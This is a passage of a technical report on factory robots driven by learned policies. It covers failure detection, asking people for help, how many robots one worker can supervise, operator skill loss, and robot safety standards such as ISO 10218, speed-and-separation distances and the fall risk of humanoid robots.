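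The guarantee also depends on new cycles resembling the recorded ones. A new lamp, a different finish on a part or a worn gripper pad may raise the scores of all good cycles, and a detector set for one false alarm per shift might then produce 20. Such changes may also lower the scores, causing the detector to miss more failures, which is harder to notice. *SAFE* sets its threshold on known tasks and applies it to new ones, so the guarantee does not strictly hold there either. A factory can record new cycles after each change, as long as it knows that something has changed.

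### Asking before acting

Detectors mostly respond after something has begun to go wrong, but a robot can also ask a person before it acts. The best-known early example is KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues presented in 2023. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the table. A language model lists possible next actions and rates how likely each is to be right. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely ones. If one action is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

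KnowNo uses conformal prediction to limit wrong decisions, whereas SAFE uses it to limit false alarms and sets no limit on missed failures. KnowNo sets its threshold using recorded situations with a known right answer, so that the right action stays on the list at least, say, 95% of the time. The number of questions the robot asks depends on how ambiguous the work is.

In a factory, this would suit choices that fit into a short list, such as which of two similar brackets belongs on a car. It doesn't help with small differences in movement, because a person can't usefully choose between two paths for pushing down a cable. It also protects only against wrong choices, so a robot may still pick the right bracket and then drop it. The best time to ask is just before a step that is hard to undo. For many tasks, that is when the gripper opens or closes, which is also when Yang and colleagues' supervisor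 intervenes.

### What the robot does while it waits

A worker may need two minutes to arrive after an alarm. Until then, the robot has to hold its position, release the part, retreat or retry. The right choice depends on what it is carrying and what has failed.

Staying still with the gripper closed is a reasonable default if the robot is holding a part in mid-air, because letting go would drop it. But a robot that stays still over a welding fixture blocks it, so the worker has to move the arm before finishing the cycle by hand.

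Releasing makes sense once something else supports the part. If a bag is already halfway into the box, the robot can open its gripper and leave the rest to the worker. If two bags are hanging from the gripper, it should lower them back into the bin before letting go.

Moving the arm back gives the worker room and lets the neighbouring machines keep running. The learned policy should not control this movement if the suspected problem is its camera or its decisions. An engineer can instead program a short path back to a safe position, which the arm follows using its joint sensors. The path may be wrong if the arm has hooked a cable, so the controller should stop the retreat if the force on the gripper rises.

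Retrying is the least disruptive response when the next attempt is likely to go differently. After a missed grasp, the robot can open its gripper, back away and take a new image. If the camera has frozen, a retry repeats the error, possibly with more force. A limit on retries prevents the robot from damaging the part or using up the takt time. The log should record each retry, since an increase in retries can be an early sign of wear. None of these responses replaces a protective stop, which has to work even if all of this software fails.

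The alarm should also include a message for the worker stating where the robot is, what it is holding and what triggered the alarm. A VLM can write this message, but the message may be wrong. In a sample of 300 cases, Pacaud and colleagues found that their judge's answers always agreed with its written reasoning. Its mistakes usually came from describing the images incorrectly. A worker who reads that the gripper is empty should therefore still check it, and a camera image sent with the message would help.

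### What has been tested in a factory

Factories use torque limits, part sensors and time limits every day, and some use AI to inspect products, as the American oven factory does. The newer detectors have been used much less in practice. SAFE, Sentinel, Guardian, I-FailSense and FPC-VLA were tested in simulation, in laboratories or on recordings, and none of the papers reports a trial on a production line. Yang and colleagues' detector has the closest link to a factory, because several of its developers worked at Xiaomi's car business, but their robots handled blocks, balls and cups.

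The clearest public example of a factory robot reporting its own problem is still the lost connection at Longcheer, which ordinary software can detect without these methods.

A factory can test a new detector by running it in the background for some weeks, without letting it stop anything, while people inspect the products as usual. Engineers then compare its alarms with the faults the inspectors found. They can measure the false alarm rate quickly because nearly every cycle is good, but measuring how many failures the detector misses takes longer. At a 99% success rate, the example station needs about 26 shifts to produce 100 failures, and even then a detector that catches 90 of them could have a true detection rate from about 83% to 94%.

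## How well can people supervise robots, and how many at once?

An alarm helps only if somebody responds correctly and in time. The calculations so far have allowed a worker two minutes to deal with a failure. In that time the worker has to do several jobs, most of which involve more thinking than physical work.

### From alarm to restart

Suppose the packaging robot at Erlangen can't push a cable down because its hook has caught on the manual. A time limit stops the arm and a lamp comes on. The worker then has to get through six steps:

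1. Notice the lamp, leave other work and go to the right robot.
2. Understand what has happened. The arm is pressing on a cable, but the cause is a hook hidden under paper.
3. Decide whether to free the cable, repack the bag or set the whole box aside.
4. Act, which may take only five seconds.
5. Verify that the box closes flat and that the arm hasn't damaged anything.
6. Return control, after telling the robot whether the box is finished.

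The last step is easy to get wrong. If the worker finishes the box by hand and the robot then resumes where it left off, it may push a second bag into the full box. The robot must also discard any movements it planned before the worker changed the scene.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this in software. Two people supervise twelve robots practising new tasks. When somebody calls for a takeover, the robot's computer deletes its planned movements and waits until the operator's virtual-reality controls are connected. If a person has to rearrange the objects by hand, the system locks the robot first.

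Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divide the effort of helping a robot into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning a solution and turning that solution into commands. They argue that thinking usually takes more effort than working the controls, and that the effort of understanding each new situation is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can handle.

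### Three ways to help

A factory can send a worker to the station, or let a remote operator either choose from a few options or steer the arm directly (teleoperation).

| | Worker at the station | Remote choice | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Full attention during the repair, plus the walk | A few seconds per call | Nearly full attention throughout |
| Network delay | No effect on the repair | Makes the answer slightly later | Affects every movement |
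| Knowledge needed | What the robot will do when it restarts | What the image shows and what each option does | The arm's position, the forces on it and anything outside the camera's view |
| Problems it can solve | Almost any, including a broken gripper | Those that fit the list | Those that the robot's own arms can solve |

Plus One Robotics, an American company that makes vision software for parcel-handling robots, sells the second kind of help. Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy* explains that the software calls a remote worker, or "crew chief", when its confidence in a pick falls below a threshold, and the crew chief shows it the correct pick. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a worker sees an empty tote on the screen and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on to the next tote. The worker needs almost no knowledge of how the arm moves, but couldn't free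 a snagged cable this way unless somebody had already programmed a movement for that and put it on the list.

Teleoperation can handle more situations, but it takes far more skill. Zhai and colleagues report that training a good teleoperator often takes weeks or months. To insert a test tube, for example, the operator has to slow down near the hole and keep the tube high enough to clear its edge. The researchers' system therefore splits the work between a teleoperator, who stays at the controls, and a floor operator, who watches the robots, calls for takeovers from a small keyboard and resets the objects.

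Delay matters much more in teleoperation because the operator continually reacts to what the arm has just done. If an arm moves at 25 centimetres a second and the whole loop takes 0.3 seconds, it travels 7.5 centimetres before a correction reaches it. Operators can compensate by moving the arm slowly or pausing after each movement, but the repair then takes longer. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* reports that Coco, a delivery-robot company, hands control to a person in under 300 milliseconds. That figure excludes the time the person needs to understand the scene, which will usually be much longer than the network delay.

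### How many robots can one person serve?

Olsen and Goodrich call the time a robot can work acceptably without attention its neglect time. At the example station, this is the time until the next failure. The interaction time is how long a person then spends on the robot. Each round lasts for the sum of the two, so one robot takes up this share of a person's time:

share = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

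A person has only one full share to give, so dividing 1 by this share gives the number of robots that would fill it. This number is the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

With two minutes per failure and the 76-second takt time, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Cycle success rate | Time between calls from one robot | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 13 minutes | 7 |
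| 98% | 63 minutes | 32 |
| 99% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 64 |
| 99.9% | 21 hours | 634 |

The formula stops being useful at the last figure. If 634 stations stood three metres apart, the row would be 1.9 kilometres long, and the worker could rarely reach a stopped robot in two minutes, let alone repair it. A remote worker wouldn't have to walk, but would still face a new problem every two minutes for the whole shift.

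Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because finding the one that most needs help takes longer and the worker remembers less about each. Olsen and Goodrich discuss letting software choose, but software that ranks robots by lack of progress may keep sending the worker to one with a broken wheel that nobody can fix remotely. The worker may also wonder why the software chose that robot, which adds to the time needed to understand the problem.

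Neglect time also depends partly on the supervisor, because someone who distrusts a robot will check it long before it fails. The formula doesn't separate how long the robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can, which is one reason it tends to overestimate how many robots people manage in practice.

### Waiting for help

Even with a constant two-minute interaction time, a worker cannot serve the full fan-out without long delays, because robots fail at irregular times and some fail while the worker is busy with another. The next table uses the standard queueing model for one person and a fixed group of machines. It assumes that failures are random and independent, and that repair times vary widely around an average of two minutes.

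| Robots and success rate | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Share of time each robot is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot at 90.2% | 13% | None | 13% |
| 4 robots at 90.2% | 50% | 1 minute | 19% |
| 7 robots at 90.2% | 79% | 2.9 minutes | 28% |
| 50 robots at 99% | 75% | 4.8 minutes | 5% |
| 50 robots at 99.9% | 8% | 10 seconds | 0.2% |

When one person supervises seven robots with a 90.2% success rate, the average stop lasts nearly five minutes, including the repair. The buffer of two finished parts in the earlier example lasts 152 seconds, so it would run out long before the robot restarted. Four robots per person would be a more sensible limit at this success rate, and even that may be too many on a line with small buffers.

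If two people share 14 robots instead of looking after seven each, the average wait falls from 2.9 minutes to 1.9, because a robot waits only when both people are busy. However, each person then has to know all 14 robots.

Crandall and Cummings (2007) model one person supervising a team of robots and assume that the robots do independent tasks. On a production line, however, a stopped robot can stop its neighbours, and a shared cause can stop many at once. If a change in the lighting triggers alarms on ten robots, and the worker spends two minutes on each, the last robot waits 18 minutes. One group alarm that points to the lighting would help more than ten separate alarms, because the worker could fix the lighting first.

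False alarms also take up the worker's time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the fan-out formula ignores them. Suppose a failure detector wrongly flags 5% of good cycles, about 19 per shift at the example station, and the worker needs 30 seconds to dismiss each alarm. The fan-out at a 99% success rate then falls from 64 to 29.

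### Testing the claim of 50 robots

Edwards writes that one person can supervise "50 or more robots at once" by stepping in only when a robot meets something unusual. His company, Plus One Robotics, sells the kind of supervision he recommends. He doesn't say how often the robots need help or how long each intervention takes, and the claim depends on both.

At the example station, one person could look after 50 robots if each succeeded 99.9% of the time. At 98%, the rate Xiaomi reported in July, 50 robots would need more than one and a half people. With only one person, about 18 of them would be standing still at any moment.

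Parcel robots work faster than that station, but their calls for help can be much shorter. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* reports that Plus One's crew chiefs typically respond within seconds. Suppose each call takes ten seconds and the crew chief spends half the time on calls, leaving room for bursts. That allows 180 calls an hour, or 3.6 for each of 50 robots. A robot making 1,300 picks an hour, the low end of Edwards' range for specialised machines, could then call for help only once in about 360 picks. This seems achievable for parcels, where a robot can often set aside a difficult item, but it requires a success rate of about 99.7% without help, and Plus One's own crew chief puts the number of robots at "20 or more".

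Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise are lower for teleoperation. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long people spent helping a single robot while it learned four tasks. It estimates from these times that ten such robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. For 50 robots, the same calculation gives 42% for the easiest task but 112% to 154% for the other three, which is more than one person could handle. These estimates rely on average times from training runs with one robot, and no one checked them by operating ten robots together.

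A rough comparison from actual work is a remote operation in Manila, whose staff look after shelf-stocking robots from the Japanese company Telexistence around the clock in more than 300 Tokyo shops. When a robot drops a can, someone may put on a virtual-reality headset to help recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Aruco reports that one operator can supervise up to about 50 robots. But Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that about 60 people do the job and that they intervene about 4% of the time.

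If there is one robot per shop and each person works 40 hours a week, about 14 people are on duty at once, each supervising 21 robots. If "4% of the time" means that each robot needs a person for 4% of its working hours, the fan-out is 25, and 50 robots would keep two people fully occupied. If it means 4% of tasks, the fan-out depends on how long each rescue takes. The figure of 50 may well describe a quiet period or a limit of the software.

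The claim is therefore plausible for quick choices on a screen, but not for two-minute repairs by hand at the success rates most factories have reported. Zhai and colleagues used two people for twelve robots. Six robots per person is a more realistic guide for robots that still need physical resets and teleoperation.

### What watching does to people

In the calculations so far, the worker responds equally well to every call. Real people don't, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft, explains why. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator then has to watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does, with less practice than before.

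Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. A worker therefore can't be relied on to watch twelve video feeds all day in case a gripper slips. An automatic alarm has to do that job, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Asking the worker to keep a log doesn't ensure that they will notice, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

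Manual skill also fades without practice. In process plants, experienced operators bring a variable to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has spent months only watching may start to overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether the machine is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. A teleoperator who rarely steers a robot arm could have the same trouble when inserting a part into a tight space.

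The third loss is situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to a stopped robot doesn't have that time. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommended or made decisions, and then let it fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness, most likely because they had processed the information actively instead of passively watching the system.

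Pooled results from 18 experiments support this trade-off. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, where +1 means the two always rise together) and worse performance once people had to take over (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in a subset of six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, although the −0.90 rests on very few results. A learned policy is well beyond that point because it chooses every movement. In one of the 18 experiments, Li, Wickens and colleagues used a simulated robot arm and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation.

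*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) investigates intermediate automation as a way to keep operators involved, but the pooled results show no intermediate level that keeps all the benefits without any of the drawbacks. If a person had to approve each grasp by a robot at a loading station, they would stay alert, but the robot would save hardly any labour.

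Researchers disagree about how far such experiments apply to real workplaces. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use results like these to predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that supervising a partly automated car led to a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as manual driving. A loading station is simpler than a power plant, so the laboratory results may fit it fairly well, but nobody seems to have tested this on a production line with learned policies.

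### Why rarer failures can mean worse handovers

A worker supervising seven robots at 90.2% reliability handles a call about every two and a half minutes, and after a week has seen every common fault many times. A worker supervising one robot at 99.99% reliability gets a call once in 26 shifts, or fewer than ten times a year. When a cable next snags, that worker may have forgotten how to free it and which button restarts the arm.

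Engineers fix the common, simple failures first, so a robot's remaining calls for help more often involve unusual problems. Workers see these problems less often and have less experience to draw on. Trusting the robot too much makes this worse. After it has handled 10,000 boxes correctly, few people will look closely at the next one, and a worker who arrives at a stopped robot may assume that the sensor is wrong because the robot is nearly always right.

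Rarer failures are still better in most cases. Suppose the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, and each repair takes ten minutes instead of two because nobody remembers what to do. The station then loses 3.8 minutes per shift instead of 7.6. But a ten-minute stop empties a buffer designed for two minutes, so the rest of the line may lose more than it did before. If a hurried worker restarts the robot with a part in the wrong place, the mistake may also outweigh all the time saved.

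Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Factories are likely to be tempted to spend less on training for their most reliable robots, because it can seem hard to justify training people for a robot that needs help only ten times a year.

### Practice and rotation

The simplest way to preserve skill is to let people do the job by hand for a short time each shift. At the nut station, a worker could load parts for 15 minutes while the robot charges, which would also keep the line running. This would preserve the worker's skill at loading nuts, but not at diagnosing robot faults.

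Drills can cover diagnosis. A trainer can stage a snagged cable or a frozen camera on a spare robot and ask the worker to go through all six steps, including the restart. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making the working system fail more often, because people would then stop trusting it. She also points out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so drills should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. For a robot, one such strategy might be to check what the gripper is holding, then what the cameras show, and only then restart.

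Rotating workers between watching robots, manual loading and inspection breaks up long periods of monitoring. Rotation partly conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' division of labour, since a teleoperator who needs months of training can't easily swap jobs every hour. A factory could rotate its floor staff and keep a few specialist teleoperators, who would practise on a simulator when calls are rare.

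Workers' attitudes also matter. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She describes watching an automated process as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to build the skills that the responsibility requires. A worker who also decides how to improve the station, or who trains others to rescue it, would have a better job and probably stay more alert.

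### Displays and requests for help

A good display shortens the second step, understanding. Along with the alarm message, it could show the last ten seconds of video and what the robot has already tried. For remote workers, it should also show what is outside the wrist camera's view, so they don't have to remember it or search for it.

The machine should also fail in an obvious way. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The display should therefore show when a robot's retries are increasing, even if the robot still completes its cycles on time.

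Fewer and better-timed requests for help would also make supervision easier. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied robots exploring tunnel-like environments. A typical fixed rule in their tests raised an alarm when a robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. They instead trained a policy on 134 simulated missions to estimate how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would add. In simulation and in a study with real users, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts, made exploration more efficient and gave novices more support without slowing experts down. An arm stuck over a welding fixture has fewer ways to carry on alone than a robot exploring a tunnel, so a factory might gain more by using such estimates to decide which stopped robot to help first.

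Both people and robots should be able to start a handover. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) concludes from tests with operators of different skill levels that supervision needs both requests from the robot and interventions started by people. For example, a worker walking past may see a crooked nut that no detector has flagged, and needs an easy way to stop the robot.

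Each of these remedies can add to the problem. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea of irony to training, procedures and design. A longer checklist may slow down a restart, and an extra warning may distract from a more important one. A factory can check whether a change helps by timing handovers before and after it and counting how often the robot stops again within a few minutes.

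### Designs that can wait

The best way to avoid a rushed handover is to remove the need to hurry. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Most factory arms can stop, hold a part and wait for ten minutes, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the pilot thinks. The pressure to hurry then comes from the production line, and a factory can reduce it with a larger buffer of parts, a spare robot or a place for the robot to set a doubtful part aside and start the next one.

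Setting parts aside can replace many urgent calls with one that isn't urgent. If the robot has room for five doubtful boxes, a worker can check all five in one visit, with time to look under the manual for the hook. This works only if the robot can let go of the part safely and the next station doesn't need that exact unit. On a car line, the next station usually does need that unit, because a particular car is due there next. A part with fresh glue also can't wait long, because the glue will start to set.

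## What keeps workers safe when the robot is wrong?

Most factory arms can stop and stay still until help arrives. The stop has to work even if the learned policy keeps sending movement commands, so factories usually use a separate, much simpler safety system to stop the arm. This system compares the arm's actual speed, position and force with fixed limits. It stops the arm if a reading exceeds a limit or if a sensor detects a person too close.

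In Suh and colleagues' camera tests, GR00T usually exceeded a joint's speed limit when the wrist camera froze. A speed monitor would stop the arm in those cases without detecting the camera fault. Engineers can write down and test every rule in such a safety system, which they can't do for a learned policy.

However, the safety system can't check whether the robot is doing its job correctly. If the packaging robot pushes a bag into the wrong box at a permitted speed, the safety system won't stop it. The system may also stop a robot that was about to move safely around somebody. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes newer designs that connect the two systems more closely. Nvidia, for example, has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and lets the robot keep working when conditions are safe. This could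 prevent needless stops, but if a trained model helps decide when to stop, the safety system can make errors that nobody listed in advance.

### How often may a safety function fail?

Safety systems can fail too. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by their average rate of dangerous failures, which are faults that leave a function unable to act when needed. The grades, called Performance Levels, run from PL a to PL e. The last column of the table gives the levels that robot standards normally call for, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

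| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure, running nonstop | Typical use on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | – |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | Very weak robots |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | Emergency stop |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | Protective stop, speed limit of 250 mm a second |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | – |

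The emergency stop has a lower level than the protective stop because it is a backup that somebody presses when something else has already gone wrong. Workers rely on the protective stop every time they walk up to the robot, because it acts automatically when a sensor detects them.

At the example station with a 76-second takt time, a robot with a 99% success rate fails about 0.47 times an hour. That is 470,000 times the highest failure rate allowed for PL d. Even with a 99.99% success rate, the robot would fail 4,700 times as often as PL d allows.

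The two rates count different events, so these ratios do not show that the policy is 470,000 times too dangerous. A policy error is any cycle that goes wrong, for example because the robot drops a nut, and it can happen while every component works perfectly. Most policy errors hurt nobody. A dangerous failure is a fault such as a relay that sticks and no longer cuts the power. It hurts someone only if the robot also moves dangerously while a person is within reach.

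Protective stops and learned policies also need different evidence. Engineers can't watch a protective stop for 1,000 years, so they calculate its safety level from the failure rates of its parts, the number of backup channels, and how reliably the system's own tests find a fault. Software and design errors need separate checks. A learned policy has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so engineers have to measure its success rate by watching it work.

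A high Performance Level doesn't guarantee that a safety function suits the job. For example, a PL d scanner that works exactly as designed can still miss a kneeling worker if the factory mounts it too high.

### Stopping with the power on or off

Machine standards distinguish three ways to stop:

- In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power to the motors at once and the brakes stop the arm. This doesn't depend on the motors working, but it can be hard on the joints, and the arm may leave its path.
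- In a category 1 stop, the motors first slow the arm under control. The controller cuts their power once it is still.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm in the same way but keep their power and hold it in position.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which cut power to the motors, so Universal Robots treated an emergency stop that left them powered as a fault. A category 2 stop keeps the motors powered so that the robot can resume quickly, which suits a station that people approach often. The safety system then has to monitor the motionless arm and cut the power if it moves.

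The newest robot standards also call for a safe "normal stop" that can be used, for example, at the end of a shift. The robot must stop without dropping its load, and workers can use this stop instead of the emergency stop whenever they want a pause.

### How far away is far enough?

The oldest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. This works well for fast, heavy arms, but workers can't help the robot without stopping it. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Roberta Nelson Shea, 2025) lists safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a fence for safeguarding a cell. Nelson Shea handles product safety at Universal Robots, which sells arms for use without fences, and has chaired the international committee on the subject.

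One alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. The robot must come to rest before the two can touch. In simplified form, the distance needed is:

S = v × (r + s) + a × r + b + c + u

- v is the person's walking speed.
- r is the time from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts braking.
- s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
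- a is the speed of the arm towards the person.
- b is the distance the arm travels while braking.
- c allows for a hand reaching ahead of the part of the body that the sensor detects.
- u allows for errors in measuring where the person and the arm are.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, covering 0.2 metres as it brakes. In those 0.6 seconds, the person walks 0.96 metres and the robot arm travels 0.4 metres. The scanner detects legs near the floor, so we add 0.85 metres for the person's outstretched arm, and 0.1 metres for measurement errors. The system must therefore begin reacting when the person is 2.31 metres away.

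Slowing the robot reduces the required distance less than one might expect. At 0.25 metres a second, with the same braking strength, the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and the required distance falls to 1.49 metres, most of which allows for the person's own walking and reaching. Factories therefore often have the robot slow when a person enters an outer zone and stop when the person enters an inner one.

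Reaction time matters more, because at the faster speed every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the distance the robot must keep from people. A large model that is fast enough to notice packing errors may therefore be far too slow to protect workers. Pacaud and colleagues' failure judge needs at least 0.7 seconds per check, so a robot that relied on something equally slow to detect people would need 3.61 metres. When the judge writes out its reasoning, a check takes 4.3 seconds, and the robot would need about 13 metres.

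In February, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced safety certification for a fenceless arm that detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. The arm has a top speed of 10 metres a second and a reach of 0.9 metres. With the example's reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it could travel 2 metres at top speed before it began to brake, so it would have to react much faster or slow down well before anyone came within reach. The announcement gives neither a reaction time nor a stopping distance. The certificate covers only the robot, so a buyer still has to assess what it carries and where it stands.

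### When touching is allowed

Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a worker but keeps the contact gentle enough to avoid injury. Most cobots that work without fences rely on it. Engineers call contact quasi-static when the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, and transient when that part can move away, such as an upper arm that swings back when bumped. The 2025 standard limits both force and pressure, and the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges.

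If a robot presses on a forearm with 100 newtons of force through 20 square centimetres of padding, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses with the same force while holding sheet metal 1 millimetre thick, and 2 centimetres of the metal's edge touch the skin, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, which is 100 times higher. A robot arm with smooth, padded covers that is safe when empty may therefore become dangerous when it picks up a part.

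Neither limit covers heat. In the introduction to the part of the standard on complete robot applications, ISO (2025) contrasts a small, hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is more harmful, and a robot could burn a worker with it even with a very light touch. A dripping glue nozzle or a heavy part that slips onto a foot would also need its own protection.

For this reason, the standard doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the gripper, the parts and the task, can be collaborative. This makes learned policies harder to assess, because a robot running one may pick up objects that nobody planned for. If someone leaves a knife in the bin of cable bags, the packaging robot might grasp it, and nobody could predict the result from tests with a soft bag.

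Engineers can measure contact force at the points where a programmed arm might hit or trap somebody. A learned policy has no fixed path, so engineers have to assume contact anywhere the safety system lets the arm go, at the highest speed it allows. Lower speed limits make this easier to test, but they slow the robot down, and it may then miss the takt time, which is the time the line allows for each unit.

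### What the 2025 robot standards require

The main safety standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is for robot makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 is for whoever builds the finished cell. Nelson Shea points out that this includes factories that assemble their own cells, though many of them assume that Part 2 doesn't apply to them.

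The old Part 1 required a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20. These include monitoring the speed, checking that a stopped arm stays still, and preventing a restart until somebody resets the system. Part 1 also has a method for measuring stopping time and distance, which an engineer needs for the calculation above.

A less strict class also exists for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the thresholds as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. Most factory arms exceed at least one of these, so they fall into the stricter class.

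Part 2 now has more than 220 pages and includes most of what used to be a separate document on collaborative work. The old edition required PL d for nearly every safety-related control. The new one lists a default level for each function, and a designer who wants a different level must do a more thorough risk assessment. Both parts add cybersecurity requirements, which matter when a learned policy sends its commands over a network.

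ISO's summaries of the main changes don't mention artificial intelligence. The usual design can still fit the standard, because the safety functions work the same way whether a program or a learned policy moves the arm. The standard is less clear about updates. Part 2 counts the "task program" as part of the application, so a factory that retrains its policy may have to check whether its old assessment still holds, especially if the robot can now pick up different objects.

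The standard also has important gaps. Part 1 doesn't apply to robots made before it was published. Part 2 excludes work with dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, and work in places open to the public. It covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform driving around, so the factory needs another standard for those.

The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that a new edition was under way in 2025, with release expected that year. A3, the Association for Advancing Automation, also publishes R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the three parts of R15.08 cover the maker, the company that sets up the robots, and the user. The user part dates from 2026, but the maker's part is a 2020 text reaffirmed without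 technical changes. It is mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to work near the robots. ISO is preparing an international counterpart, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, but the draft excludes robots that have to balance.

### The robot that falls when it stops

Two-legged robots are an exception to the assumption so far that a robot is safer without power, because they have to keep moving their joints to stay upright. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). If a humanoid loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint.

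If a robot 1.7 metres tall fell like a stiff pole pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at roughly 7 metres a second, 28 times the reduced speed that the standard allows for an arm. A real robot bends at the knees and may fall more slowly, but it could still hit anyone standing closer than its height plus the length of whatever it is holding out.

None of the ordinary stops solves this. A category 0 stop makes the robot fall. A category 1 stop could work if the robot first sat or knelt down, but that takes time and needs working legs. A category 2 stop keeps it standing, but the motors still have power, so the worker's safety depends on the balancing software and on every sensor and joint needed for balance.

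David Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, argues that humanoids may need safety functions up to PL e, depending on where they work. Brandt is the technology chief of Universal Robots, whose arms compete with humanoids for some jobs, but the physical risk exists regardless of his commercial interest. A dead battery or a broken knee joint can bring down a robot even if its software is perfect.

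No existing ISO standard covers the risks of balancing robots moving around factories. According to a 2025 proposal for a new standard, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment, ISO 10218 omits the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

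The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, on legs or on wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment and the requirements can still change substantially.

Part 1 of ISO's safety standard for humanoid robots, which covers the robot itself, is due around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, calls the three-year schedule fast for a standard. Factories will also need Part 2, on setting up the robot for a particular job, which ISO plans to develop separately.

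Until then, the simplest solution is to keep people away. Digit works behind plexiglass at the car-parts plant in South Carolina. A barrier like this has to stop workers from reaching in and withstand the robot falling against it. But the barrier removes one of the humanoid's main selling points, which is that it can take a person's place on a line without the station being rebuilt.

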